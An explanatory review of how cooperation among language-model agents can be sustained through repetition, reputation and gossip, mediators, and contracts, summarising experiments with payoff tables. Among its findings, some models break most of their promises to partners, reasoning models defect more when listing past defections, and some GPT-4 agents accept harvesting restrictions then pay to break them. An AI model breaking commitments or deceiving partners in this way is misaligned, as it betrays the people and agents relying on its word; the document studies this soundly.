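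Fontana and colleagues tested three older models over 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too. Llama 2 defected against partners that cooperated in up to 40% of rounds and became cooperative when they did so in more than about two-thirds. GPT-3.5 kept cooperating in 20% to 40% of rounds even when its partner mostly defected. These results describe the models' dispositions better than their understanding of repeated play. The partners' choices didn't depend on what the models did, so defecting in every round would have earned the most, and Llama 3's low cooperation was close to the best reply.

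Language models can do well against partners that do respond. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), they played an Axelrod-style tournament with 240 classical strategies and did about as well as the best-known of these, and sometimes better. Newer models produce very different strategies depending on the attitude a user requests. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neutral strategies from Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Mini scored between 0.88 and 1 for cooperation with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. Aggressive strategies scored 0 for Claude, 0.006 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.41 for Gemini. Repetition makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish agent with a suitable partner, but it may not produce cooperation between two agents whose users have both asked for aggression.

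### When a longer record makes things worse

The three-round rule shows that a short history can be enough to sustain cooperation. More history can't hurt an agent that is able to ignore it, but language models don't always do so. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of seven open models played four repeated dilemmas for up to 500 rounds at δ = 0.99. The models knew this probability, were instructed to maximise their long-term reward, and reasoned in writing before each move. The study varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in three of the games when the models could see 2 past rounds and when they could see 80.

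| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 → 80 | Public Goods Game, 2 → 80 | Traveler's Dilemma, 2 → 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 |
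| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 |

Across all four games, Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. The Prisoner's Dilemma was mostly unaffected. Five models almost always cooperated there, and an agent has nothing to retaliate against in a record without defections, however long it is.

Liu and colleagues tested whether long prompts alone explained the drop in cooperation. In the Trust Game, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, so the drop came from old defections that stayed visible. Written reasoning often reduced cooperation further. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.3 with 80 rounds in view always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned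 first. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models spend much of their reasoning listing past defections, which makes another one easier to justify.

Fine-tuning also reduced the effect. After Mistral 7B was fine-tuned on Public Goods Game examples containing reasoning about long-term benefits, its cooperation in the Trust Game with 80 rounds in view rose from 34.8% to 100%. The examples were selected only for their reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. The test also paired the model with copies of itself, so it doesn't show whether the model would still retaliate against a defector.

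A long record can also mislead a model into cooperating with a partner that always defects. In Fontana and colleagues' experiment, Llama 2 stopped cooperating with such a partner within about ten rounds. When given the full history, it gradually resumed cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated fully, even though its partner had never cooperated. When given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting.

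Together these results favour a short window of recent rounds, which a platform can set without changing the agents. The evidence isn't strong yet, because Liu and colleagues ran each setting only three times, on models with at most about 120 billion parameters, and some of their averages combine runs that ended in nearly full cooperation with runs that ended in almost none.

### Reputation among strangers

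On a large marketplace, A may never meet B again. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) analyses this case with a *donation game*, in which one agent decides whether to give up c so that another gains b. The agents then change roles and partners, and no pair meets twice. If only the two parties know what happened, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is for everyone to refuse help forever. If all agents can see the record, helping can be an equilibrium when they value the next round at least c/b times as much as the present one.

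In the running example, careful work takes 1 point from the agent and gives its partner 2, so the threshold c/b is 1/2, the same as for grim trigger. An agent that defects keeps 1 point now but loses the 2 points that its next partner would have given it. The record must stay attached to the agent, which it won't if A can discard its name and register under a new one.

The agents also need a rule for judging each other by their records. Under *image scoring*, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, each act of help raises an agent's score and each refusal lowers it. Others help agents with good scores and refuse the rest. The flaw in this rule is that an agent lowers its own score when it refuses to help one with a bad score, so a third agent may then refuse to help it.

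Suppose C has a bad reputation because it refused to help B, whose reputation was good. A then meets C and decides whether to give up 1 point to help it. Afterwards, with probability δ = 0.8, A meets B, who will do work worth 2 points for A if A has a good reputation. Under image scoring, refusing C gives A a bad reputation, so B refuses A and A ends with 0. If A helps C, it keeps its good reputation and expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points from B, or 0.6 after subtracting the point it gave up. A therefore does better by helping C. If every agent reasons this way, C loses nothing by refusing others, and the threat that kept agents cooperating disappears.

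The *standing* rule fixes this by making an agent's name depend on whom it refused. Refusing someone with a good name is an offence, but refusing someone with a bad name is justified and does not harm the refuser's name. *Stern judging* also gives a bad name to anyone who helps an offender. The table shows A's name after each choice and the points A then expects.

| Rule | A refuses C | A helps C |
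|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | bad name, 0 | good name, 0.6 |
| Simple standing | good name, 1.6 | good name, 0.6 |
| Stern judging | good name, 1.6 | bad name, −1 |

Under simple standing, A refuses to help C because helping would lower its payoff and refusing carries no penalty. Stern judging widens the gap from 1 point to 2.6. It also deals with what Tewolde and colleagues call second-order free riders, agents that cooperate with everybody and leave punishment to others. Simple standing lets these agents keep a good reputation.

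Both rules belong to the *leading eight*, a family of norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified in 2004 as able to keep cooperation stable. Each norm determines whether the helper gets a good or bad name in eight situations, one for each combination of the helper's current name, the recipient's name, and the choice to help or refuse. The verdict is the same under all the norms in five of these situations. In the four where the recipient has a good name, the helper gets a good name for helping, even after an earlier offence, and a bad one for refusing. In the fifth, an agent with a good name keeps it when it refuses to help an offender. The norms differ in the remaining three situations, which all involve recipients with bad names, and the two possible verdicts in each of the three produce eight norms.

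These norms need more information than image scoring does. To judge A's refusal of C, an observer must know C's reputation at the time, which depends on how C treated its own partners, what their reputations were, and so on. A platform can avoid tracing this history by storing one label per agent and updating it after each job. Whether it should supply this extra context is less clear than the theory suggests. Tewolde and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about this, and that simple judgements of a person's own actions explain human behaviour better.

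### Agents that disagree about who is good

A public label also means that agents don't have to agree on reputations among themselves. Suppose each agent keeps private notes instead, and a fourth agent, D, never learned that C had refused B. When A refuses C, D sees an unprovoked refusal and records A as bad. D then refuses A, and A, which knows of no offence of its own, records D as bad. One missed observation has put two well-behaved agents in conflict, and every agent that watches them has to decide which one is at fault. A misread delivery would have the same effect. Image scoring is less vulnerable to this spread of disagreement, because judging A's action requires no opinion about C.

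Wu and Silva (2026) report in *Gossip Agents* that biologists have found that disagreement of this kind can undermine cooperation, and that no cooperative norm is stable under evolution if agents form their opinions independently. Gossip can help by bringing opinions closer together, and some researchers have calculated how much gossip a population needs.

### Gossip among language models

The question is whether LLM agents use reputations when doing so benefits them. An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), gave agents access to records of one another's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues object that the game had a fixed number of rounds, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. Agents that cooperated therefore can't have been following their incentives throughout the game.

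Zhu and colleagues therefore used a game with no fixed end and a weight of 0.99 on each following round. After every meeting, the recipient posted a public message about the other agent in one of five tones, from praise to severe criticism. They ran eight models five times each, with and without these messages. The table shows the share of decisions in which agents helped.

| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
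|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | chat | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | chat | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| o4-mini | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Kimi K2 | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | reasoning | 0.00 | 0.69 |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, though the lower figures are uncertain, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.24. The reasoning models followed the theory most closely. They never helped without gossip, and they mostly refused even with gossip when the number of rounds was fixed. Some chat models kept helping in the fixed-length game, even though this reduced their own rewards. The reasoning models also tended to help more when future rounds counted for more. Li and Shirado found that reasoning makes models selfish, but here that selfishness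 led the reasoning models to cooperate once their reputations were at stake.

In a single swap, messages have no effect because A would promise careful work whatever it intended. Here, the recipient reports on another agent's past behaviour. It will never meet that agent again, so it has little to gain from lying, but it also has no direct reason to tell the truth. Zhu and colleagues note that universal refusal remains an equilibrium if agents post false reports or ignore the reports. In practice, the models usually praised help. When they saw a refusal, the reasoning models mostly criticised it, while the chat models tended to comment neutrally.

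When the researchers replaced the written messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention about what the digits meant. Even with a convention, several models did worse than they had with written messages. This is probably because a sentence can explain a refusal as well as report it, and agents following a norm such as standing need that explanation to tell punishment from selfishness.

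How far such messages travel can also affect cooperation. Wu and Silva found this when they simulated agents that learn by trial and error in groups that change at random, with the payoffs of the running example, and varied the distance over which the agents shared their opinions. In a second game, where agents pick apples that stop growing back if an area is stripped bare, gossip led to higher rewards and more peaceful behaviour. But each agent's reputation counted directly towards its own reward. The result therefore shows how information spreads through a population, but it doesn't show that reputation can restrain agents whose objectives are unchanged.

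*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) avoids that shortcut by training an agent, again a simple learner and not a language model, to maximise only its own points. This is hard because the reward for helping arrives late and indirectly. Someone judges the act, the judgement changes the agent's reputation, and a third party later treats the agent better. Standard learning methods missed this connection and ended up treating every partner alike. Lin and colleagues' agent instead used public observations to model how others respond to reputations, then calculated how its own choices would affect its later payoff through those responses. It reached 99% of the payoff under full cooperation and learned to distinguish between partners with good and bad reputations. The other agents followed simple standing or stern judging throughout, so a selfish learner can fit into a society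 that already enforces such a norm. Whether a group of these learners would establish one is a harder question, because each would be adjusting to rules that the others were still changing.

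## How can a mediator that nobody has to use sustain cooperation?

Repetition and reputation work only if someone can respond to a defection later. A and B could cooperate even in a single swap, with no record and no second meeting, if each could delegate its choice to a third party that knows whether the other has also delegated. Such a *mediator* publishes a plan in advance, acts for the players who delegate to it, and lets the rest act for themselves. Tewolde and colleagues compare it to a navigation system, which can coordinate the routes of the drivers who choose to follow it.

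In the swap, the mediator could be a service that the marketplace runs. An agent that delegates gives the service control over its side of the job, including how much computing to use. If A could delegate and still hand over hasty work, the mediator would be no more useful than an adviser.

### A plan for the swap

If both agents delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent. The payoff table gains a row and a column:

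| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B acts for itself, delegating earns A the same as defecting, because the mediator defects on A's behalf. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting. It also strictly dominates cooperating, which earns A at least 1 point less whatever B does.

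If A thinks B will delegate with probability r, A expects to earn r points more by delegating than by defecting. A therefore has a reason to delegate even if it thinks B probably won't, and it loses nothing by delegating if B defects. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game, but an agent has a reason to switch to delegating unless it is certain its partner won't delegate.

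Selection also works in the mediator's favour. Suppose a fraction x of the agents on a marketplace delegate and the rest defect. Delegators earn 1 + x on average and defectors earn 1, so replicator dynamics gives

dx/dt = x²(1 − x).

The share of delegators grows for every mix of the two types, whereas without a mediator the share of cooperators always shrinks. Growth is slow while delegators are rare, because they seldom meet each other.

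### One refusal among three players

In the three-player Public Goods Game, the mediator's corresponding plan is to contribute for everyone if all three players delegate. Otherwise, those who delegated keep their points. If both partners delegate, a player earns 1.5 by delegating too and 1 by keeping its point. In every other case, the two choices earn the same. Delegating again weakly dominates keeping, but now a single refusal ends cooperation for everybody.

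A more lenient mediator would keep contributing for the two remaining players. The player who refused would then get 2 points instead of the 1.5 it would get by delegating, so it would have a reason to refuse.

A strict mediator, which cooperates only if every player delegates, secures cooperation less often as the group grows. If each player independently delegates 95% of the time, all of them do so in 86% of games with three players, but in only 28% of games with 25. Delegation also spreads more slowly with three players than with two. The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x³(1 − x)/2, where x is the share of the population that delegates. When that share is 10%, it grows one-twentieth as fast as in the two-player swap.

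### Where delegating is not a dominant choice

In the swap, defection is the best reply to anything a partner does, so the mediator can safely defect for a lone delegator. The Traveler's Dilemma has no action that is always the best reply. Suppose the mediator names a price of 5 for both sellers if both delegate, and 2 for a lone delegator. The table compares A's earnings from delegating with the most it could earn by naming its own price.

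| | B names 2 | B names 3 | B names 4 | B names 5 | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A's best own price** | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| **A delegates** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

If B delegates, A does best by delegating too, so joint delegation is an equilibrium. But if B names a price of 4 or 5, A does better by naming its own price. No other plan for the mediator fixes this, because A's best reply to 4 differs from its best reply to 5, and a mediator that can't see B's price can't match both. Tewolde and colleagues note that no mediator can make delegation weakly dominant in this game or in the Trust Game.

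A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will either delegate or name 5, its best alternative to delegating is to name 4, and delegating is better once the chance that B delegates exceeds 2 in 7. The step-by-step reasoning that leads sellers down to 2 in the original game now leads them to delegate. It still rules out 5 and then 4, but delegating is at least as good as any price against a rival that will name 2 or 3 or delegate. Two sellers who reason this way earn 5 each.

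In the Trust Game, the mediator invests and shares the proceeds if both players delegate. If only the investor delegates, the mediator doesn't invest, and if only the owner delegates, it keeps the proceeds for the owner. When the other player delegates, refusing to do so cuts a player's payoff from 10 to at most 4, so delegation by both is again an equilibrium. Delegating is weakly dominant for the owner because the mediator can play the owner's dominant action when the investor doesn't delegate. The investor has no dominant action, and the mediator has to choose for it without knowing what an independent owner will do.

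A mediator with more information could avoid the problem. If it saw the price of a seller that refused to delegate before setting the other seller's price, it could set 4 against a price of 5, 3 against 4, and 2 against anything lower. A lone delegator would then always get the best available reply, a seller that refused would get at most 2, and delegating would be weakly dominant. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz (2007) study how the power of mediators varies with what they know. Their main result is that a natural class of mediators can make fair and efficient outcomes stable against groups of defectors in a very wide class of games.

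### Groups that refuse together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but two companies could instruct their agents to refuse the mediator together. In a *strong equilibrium*, no group of players can change strategies together so that every member gains. The running example has no strong equilibrium without a mediator. One agent would leave mutual cooperation to earn 3, and both together would leave mutual defection to earn 2 each. With the mediator, joint delegation is a strong equilibrium, because no outcome gives both agents more than 2. Joint delegation is also a strong equilibrium under the strict plan for the Public Goods Game, because two players who refuse together can earn at most 2 points between them, compared with 3 if they delegate.

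Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (2009). In their model, players can send messages to the mediator, which has a joint strategy for every possible group of senders. A *mediated equilibrium* results if some strategy of the mediator makes it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz found that players never need to send more than the decision to delegate, and that in a symmetric game some mediated equilibrium always achieves the highest possible total payoff.

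Symmetry helps because every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which all n players use the same strategy and get the same payoff, v. The mediator can play the outcome with the highest total payoff, W, and assign the roles in it by lot, so that each player expects W/n. If one player refuses, the mediator plays the equilibrium strategy for the others, and the one that refused gets at most v. Since W is at least nv, no player gains by refusing alone. Stability against groups that refuse together requires more.

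Players can also make their commitments depend on each other without a mediator. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes contracts in which each player's commitment to honour the contract is conditional on the other's. The difficulty is that such commitments can be circular. If A commits to cooperate exactly when B's commitment makes B cooperate, and B makes the same commitment about A, then mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the two commitments. The mediator's plan avoids this circularity because it depends only on who delegated.

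*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows how to avoid the circularity more generally. It proves that in two-player games, voluntary conditional commitments can support much the same payoffs as the folk theorem allows in repeated games, including very unequal ones.

### Mediators that learn their plan

A designer can write the plan by hand for the small games above, but researchers have also tried to train mediators for games where the best plan is not obvious. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Lanier and colleagues (2021) argued that existing mediators that punish refusal produce poor results whenever play is not at the equilibrium. Their Pareto Mediator tries to improve the payoffs of the agents that delegate without making any of them worse off. They found it simple and effective in experiments, but left theoretical guarantees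 to later work.

Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside the agents. Each agent learned only from its own experience and reward, so any cooperation had to serve its own interest. The mediator's reward was the combined reward of the agents that delegated to it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where a lone defector gains 7 and a lone cooperator loses 5, agents without a mediator cooperated less than 1% of the time. With the mediator, both agents delegated about 96% of the time. The mediator also learned the plan described earlier, cooperating 98% of the time when both agents delegated and about 1% when only one did.

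Having the mediator maximise the delegators' total payoff was enough to sustain cooperation with two players but not with three. Ivanov and colleagues used a three-player public goods game with a multiplier of 2, in which two contributors each gain 1/3 of a point even if the third agent contributes nothing. The mediator therefore contributed for any two agents that delegated. The third agent gained 4/3 points by staying out, more than the 1 point it would have gained by delegating.

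The researchers then added two conditions. An agent that delegates should do at least as well, on average, as it would have done outside, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would have done inside. When the mediator acts for agent i, training in effect maximises

Σⱼ∈C rⱼ + λᵢrᵢ − Σⱼ∉C μⱼrⱼ,

where C is the group of delegating agents and r is an agent's reward. The weights λ and μ rise while a condition fails and fall when there is room to spare. In the three-player game, the ideal mediator contributes for a pair with probability 3/4, because staying out then earns 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as joining. The trained mediator settled on 0.774. The table compares the two mediators, with rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

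| Players, multiplier | Maximises total only: delegation, reward | With both conditions: delegation, reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 66%, 0.652 | 92%, 0.891 |
| 10, 2 | 16%, 0.005 | 96%, 0.827 |
| 25, 5 | 12%, 0.014 | 93%, 0.817 |

Longer commitments made it easier for the mediator to sustain cooperation. In one two-round game, the first agent lost 1 point in round one and gained 2 in round two if both agents cooperated, while defection earned nothing. The first agent almost never delegated in round one when agents could delegate one round at a time, but it did so 99% of the time when delegation covered both rounds, because it then gained 1 point overall.

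These mediators learned to withstand refusals by individual agents, but not by groups. With 25 agents, more than 33 million groups might refuse together, and Ivanov and colleagues left that problem to future work. Their games were also simple, and they already knew the best outcome.

Tewolde and colleagues say they ran the first test of mediation with language models. The models themselves proposed the plans and voted on them. They also found that GPT-4o sometimes recognised a dominant action but still chose at random between actions to "stay unpredictable".

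### Who writes the plan?

A mediator only has to offer each agent more than it would get by refusing, so whoever writes the plan can give most of the benefit to one side. Suppose B's owner runs the mediator. When both agents delegate, it could use the same lopsided pattern that repetition can support, always cooperating on A's behalf but defecting on B's behalf 40% of the time. A would still delegate, since it would average 1.2 points instead of the 1 it gets by refusing. An operator could also use a fair plan and charge each agent a fee of just under 1 point whenever both delegate.

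Ivanov and colleagues found the same problem with a mediator that did not favour either agent. They gave the second agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma an extra action that earned its partner 5 points and itself nothing. The mediator that maximised the total chose this sacrifice, so the second agent refused to delegate and both agents defected. With the two conditions added, the mediator chose the sacrifice about 40% of the time and mutual cooperation about 60%. Both agents then delegated almost always and earned about 4.35 points in total, of which the second agent received about 1.2. Ivanov and colleagues call their mediator fair because no agent does worse by delegating than by acting alone. This is a low standard for a marketplace, and B's owner also meets it in the example above.

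Competition between mediators might give agents better terms, but only if the agents can agree on which mediator to use. If A and B delegate to different mediators, each of which cooperates only when both agents delegate to it, both mediators defect. An established mediator can therefore keep its users even when a rival offers a fairer split.

### Who checks that the mediator follows it?

Delegating is safe in the swap only because the mediator reliably defects for a lone delegator. If it instead cooperates with probability e, an agent that delegates while its partner defects expects 1 − e points, less than it would get by defecting itself. The mediator could also betray A when both agents have delegated, by secretly defecting for B. Its operator would have an obvious motive to do this if B were paying it. If the probability of betrayal is e, A expects 2(1 − e) points, so it should refuse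 to delegate once it thinks betrayal is more likely than not.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) points to a related result from auction theory that many standard mechanisms are unworkable when the auctioneer can exploit bidders' information and nothing else constrains the auctioneer. A mediator that handles many agents' jobs could similarly misuse what it learns.

Trusted hardware can provide part of the check. Schlegel and Sun describe processors that run code in an isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Through *remote attestation*, the processor gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which code is running there. Before they delegate, A and B could use this proof to confirm that the mediator is running the published plan. The protection is incomplete, since researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory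 use.

Attestation is also most useful when the agents can understand the code. They can read a two-line plan like the one for the swap and work out their payoffs. If the mediator is a trained neural network, like that of Ivanov and colleagues, attestation would show which network is running, but the agents would still have to test how it treats a lone delegator.

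## How can contracts and fines sustain cooperation?

A contract penalizes defection but leaves each agent in control of its own work, whereas a mediator takes over an agent's side of the job. Suppose A and B agree before the swap that an agent that defects on a cooperator will pay its partner p points. The marketplace deducts the payment automatically, so neither agent can back out after delivery.

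| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | p, 3 − p |
| **A defects** | 3 − p, p | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 for cooperating and 3 − p for defecting. If B defects, A gets p for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Cooperating is therefore dominant whenever p is above 1, so the 2-point payment in the earlier example was more than enough. A payment above 1 outweighs both the point A would gain by exploiting B and the point A would lose by cooperating with a defector. When both cooperate, neither pays and each keeps its 2 points.

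### Contracts among many agents

With more than two players, the contract also has to specify who receives the payment. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, split it equally among the other players, and this rule works in any game with a finite number of actions. Let a* be a combination of actions that every player prefers to the equilibrium they would otherwise reach. Each player who departs from a* pays a total of D, divided equally among the other n − 1 players. If the players choose actions a, player i ends up with

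uᵢ(a) − D·dᵢ + (D/(n − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ dⱼ,

where uᵢ is its payoff in the base game and dᵢ is 1 if it departs from a* and 0 if it complies. The last term is what player i receives from others, which doesn't depend on its own action. Complying is therefore dominant whenever D is larger than the most any player could gain by departing from a*, whatever the others do. The payments always sum to zero, so the contract adds no points to the system.

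In the three-player Public Goods Game, a player always gains 0.5 by keeping its point, so any fine D above 0.5 makes contributing the better choice. With D = 0.6, a lone free-rider ends with 1.4 points instead of the 1.5 it would get by contributing, and the two contributors get 1.3 each instead of the 1 they would get without the contract. Unlike retaliation, the contract hurts only the free-rider.

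Contracts can also produce a dominant choice in the Traveler's Dilemma, which ordinary mediators can't. A seller never gains more than 3 points by naming a price below 5, so a contract that makes sellers pay more than 3 points for doing so makes 5 the dominant choice. The sellers may need to leave a deposit, because a seller that names 4 against a rival's 2 earns nothing and still owes more than 3 points.

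If a contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a single refusal leaves the whole group in the base game, as it does with a strict mediator.

Contracts and fines also require someone to check what each agent did, and in the swap, hasty work looks fine on delivery. Suppose an inspector recognises hasty work with probability h and mistakes careful work for hasty work with probability f, and each agent judged hasty pays its partner p. Defecting then raises an agent's expected payment by (h − f)p, which must exceed the 1 point it gains by defecting if the contract is to deter it. If the inspector catches 80% of hasty work and misjudges 10% of careful work, p must be above about 1.43. If the inspector judged both kinds of work hasty equally often, no payment would deter defection.

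### Who sets the payments?

Ronald Coase's 1960 article on harmful side effects gives a reason to expect agents to reach such agreements themselves. In A's half of the swap, careful work costs A 1 point and gives B 2. If A is free to do hasty work, B will offer A between 1 and 2 points to be careful. If B is entitled to careful work, A would have to pay B at least 2 points for permission to be hasty, but would save only 1. A works carefully in both cases, and the legal rule affects only who pays. This holds if bargaining and enforcement cost nothing, but Coase stressed that they usually cost something. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) cites economists who speculate that AI agents could reduce those costs dramatically.

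Even when bargaining is easy, the result depends partly on how the agents make their offers. In 2005, Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied games in which players independently and simultaneously announce binding payments before they choose actions. They showed that the outcome can be inefficient even when the players know everything about the game and enforcement is free.

A version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3.5 points instead of 3 shows why. Suppose A and B have each promised to compensate the other for defecting. A can replace its promise with one to return anything B pays it and to pay B 1.1 points if B cooperates. B's promise now has no effect. A defects because its new promise doesn't depend on its own action. B cooperates because that earns it 1.1 points, while defecting would earn it 1. A ends with 2.4 points, more than the 2 it would get from mutual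 cooperation.

No other set of promises solves this. Mutual cooperation produces 4 points in total, so at least one agent gets 2 or fewer and would gain by making the switch. In the running example, however, the switch earns slightly less than 2 points, so promises of full compensation can still sustain cooperation, but only barely. A jointly signed contract avoids the problem because A can't change its part while B remains bound by the rest.

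Economists have also looked for fixes that keep the payments voluntary. In 2003, when Jackson and Wilkie's result was still a working paper, Akira Yamada proposed changing the contracts that players can offer. In 2025, Geffner and colleagues proposed that players commit to payments in small, capped instalments, and continue only while everyone agrees. If A started to change its promise, B could stop the process after one instalment.

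Another approach lets one agent propose a complete contract that the other can only accept or reject. Haupt and colleagues proved in 2024 that if learning agents can agree to binding transfers from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium maximises their total payoff. In the running example, B gets 1 point if it rejects A's proposal, so it accepts any contract that gives it more. A can propose a contract that requires both to cooperate, imposes a large penalty for defecting, and has B pay A 0.9 points. A then gets 2.9 and B gets 1.1. Because A keeps nearly everything above B's 1 point, it wants the total to be as large as possible. It therefore won't settle for mutual defection, which remains an equilibrium when agents decide separately whether to sign a standard contract. However, the split is very unequal, so a marketplace operator who wants fair outcomes would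 have to regulate who proposes.

### Language models as negotiators

The first experiments gave language models a contract with most terms already fixed. In 2023, Yocum and colleagues tested contracts like those used in reinforcement learning on language-model agents in Minecraft. Yan and colleagues then tested simpler games. In one, GPT-4 ran one of two coconut shops and could propose a penalty for defecting. The payoffs were those of the running example, multiplied by ten and paid in dollars.

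In a published transcript, GPT-4 proposed a $15 fine for defecting. It calculated that a lone defector would then keep $15 of its $30, less than the $20 it would earn by cooperating. The fine corresponds to 1.5 points in the running example, safely above the threshold. But the model reasoned less well about the game without a contract. It planned to cooperate if the other shop refused the contract, although defecting would then have earned it $10 more whatever the other shop did.

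When contracts were available, the GPT-4 agents reached mutual cooperation in about one round. Yan and colleagues report that average earnings rose from 10 to 30, but mutual cooperation pays only 20 in their published prompt, so the size of the gain is unclear. In a public goods game, the agents contributed everything in eight of ten runs. In one run, an agent rejected the proposed contracts and kept its money, and the others copied it until none of them used contracts.

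Their hardest test was Harvest, where four agents collect apples that grow faster when other apples are nearby. The contract charged agents for taking apples with few others nearby. With the contract, the apples lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13, and rewards rose by about a third. But the agents did worse when they could also decide whom to contract with and for how long. GPT-4 agents sometimes agreed to a restriction on harvesting and then paid the penalty for breaking it.

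### Promises, words and programs

Wyse and colleagues let models write the contract terms themselves, in a test called CT-Bench. Two players cross a four-by-four board, and to enter a square, a player must give up a chip of that square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip it has left, but scores nothing if it doesn't get there. Many routes need both colours, so the players have to help each other.

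In the main version, a player can promise to pay for some of its partner's moves and later break the promise. A player that has already received the help it needs has no reason to help in return. The researchers compared promises alone with three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before the first move.

For a contract in words, the negotiation was the agreement. Another model, acting as judge, read it before each move and decided whether the partner had to provide a chip. For a tile contract, the judge turned the agreement into a list of squares and who would provide the chip for each. Both players had to approve the list, and software then transferred the chips. A player that couldn't provide a chip it owed scored zero. A points contract, also enforced by software, let each player promise the other up to 20 points on reaching the goal.

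The table shows the two players' combined score as a share of the maximum. The first column gives the share of promises each model broke when it had no contract.

| Model | Promises broken | Promises only | Contract in words | Points contract | Tile contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
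| Llama 4 Scout | 53% | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 30B | 94% | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Average | – | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Only the tile contract clearly raised the average, and the whole gain came from the three models that did worst with promises alone. The other three were already doing fairly well and changed by at most 0.02. Qwen3 30B, which had broken almost all its promises, gained the most. But broken promises can't fully explain the gains, because Llama 4 Scout broke more than half of its promises and gained nothing from the contract.

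A second version of the game supports the idea that tile contracts help by making promises binding. In this version, players swapped chips immediately instead of promising to hand them over later, so they had fewer chances to break a promise. The tile contract raised the average score only from 0.81 to 0.84.

Contracts in words did slightly worse than promises alone. The difference was largest on boards where each player needed exactly two chips from the other. On those boards, both players finished 46% of the time with a contract in words, 61% with promises only and 79% with a tile contract. The judge made only 3 errors in the 1,155 moves it approved under contracts in words, so bad judging doesn't explain the difference.

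The more likely reason is that the models treated incomplete agreements as complete. On these boards, word and tile contracts both covered about 2.6 of the 4 moves per game that the players needed between them, so the players still had to make further deals. They proposed only 1.4 of these per game after signing a word contract, compared with 3.0 after signing a tile contract. When models turned down a deal, they gave the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under word contracts and 74% under tile contracts. Tile contracts list the squares explicitly, which may make it easier to notice what is missing.

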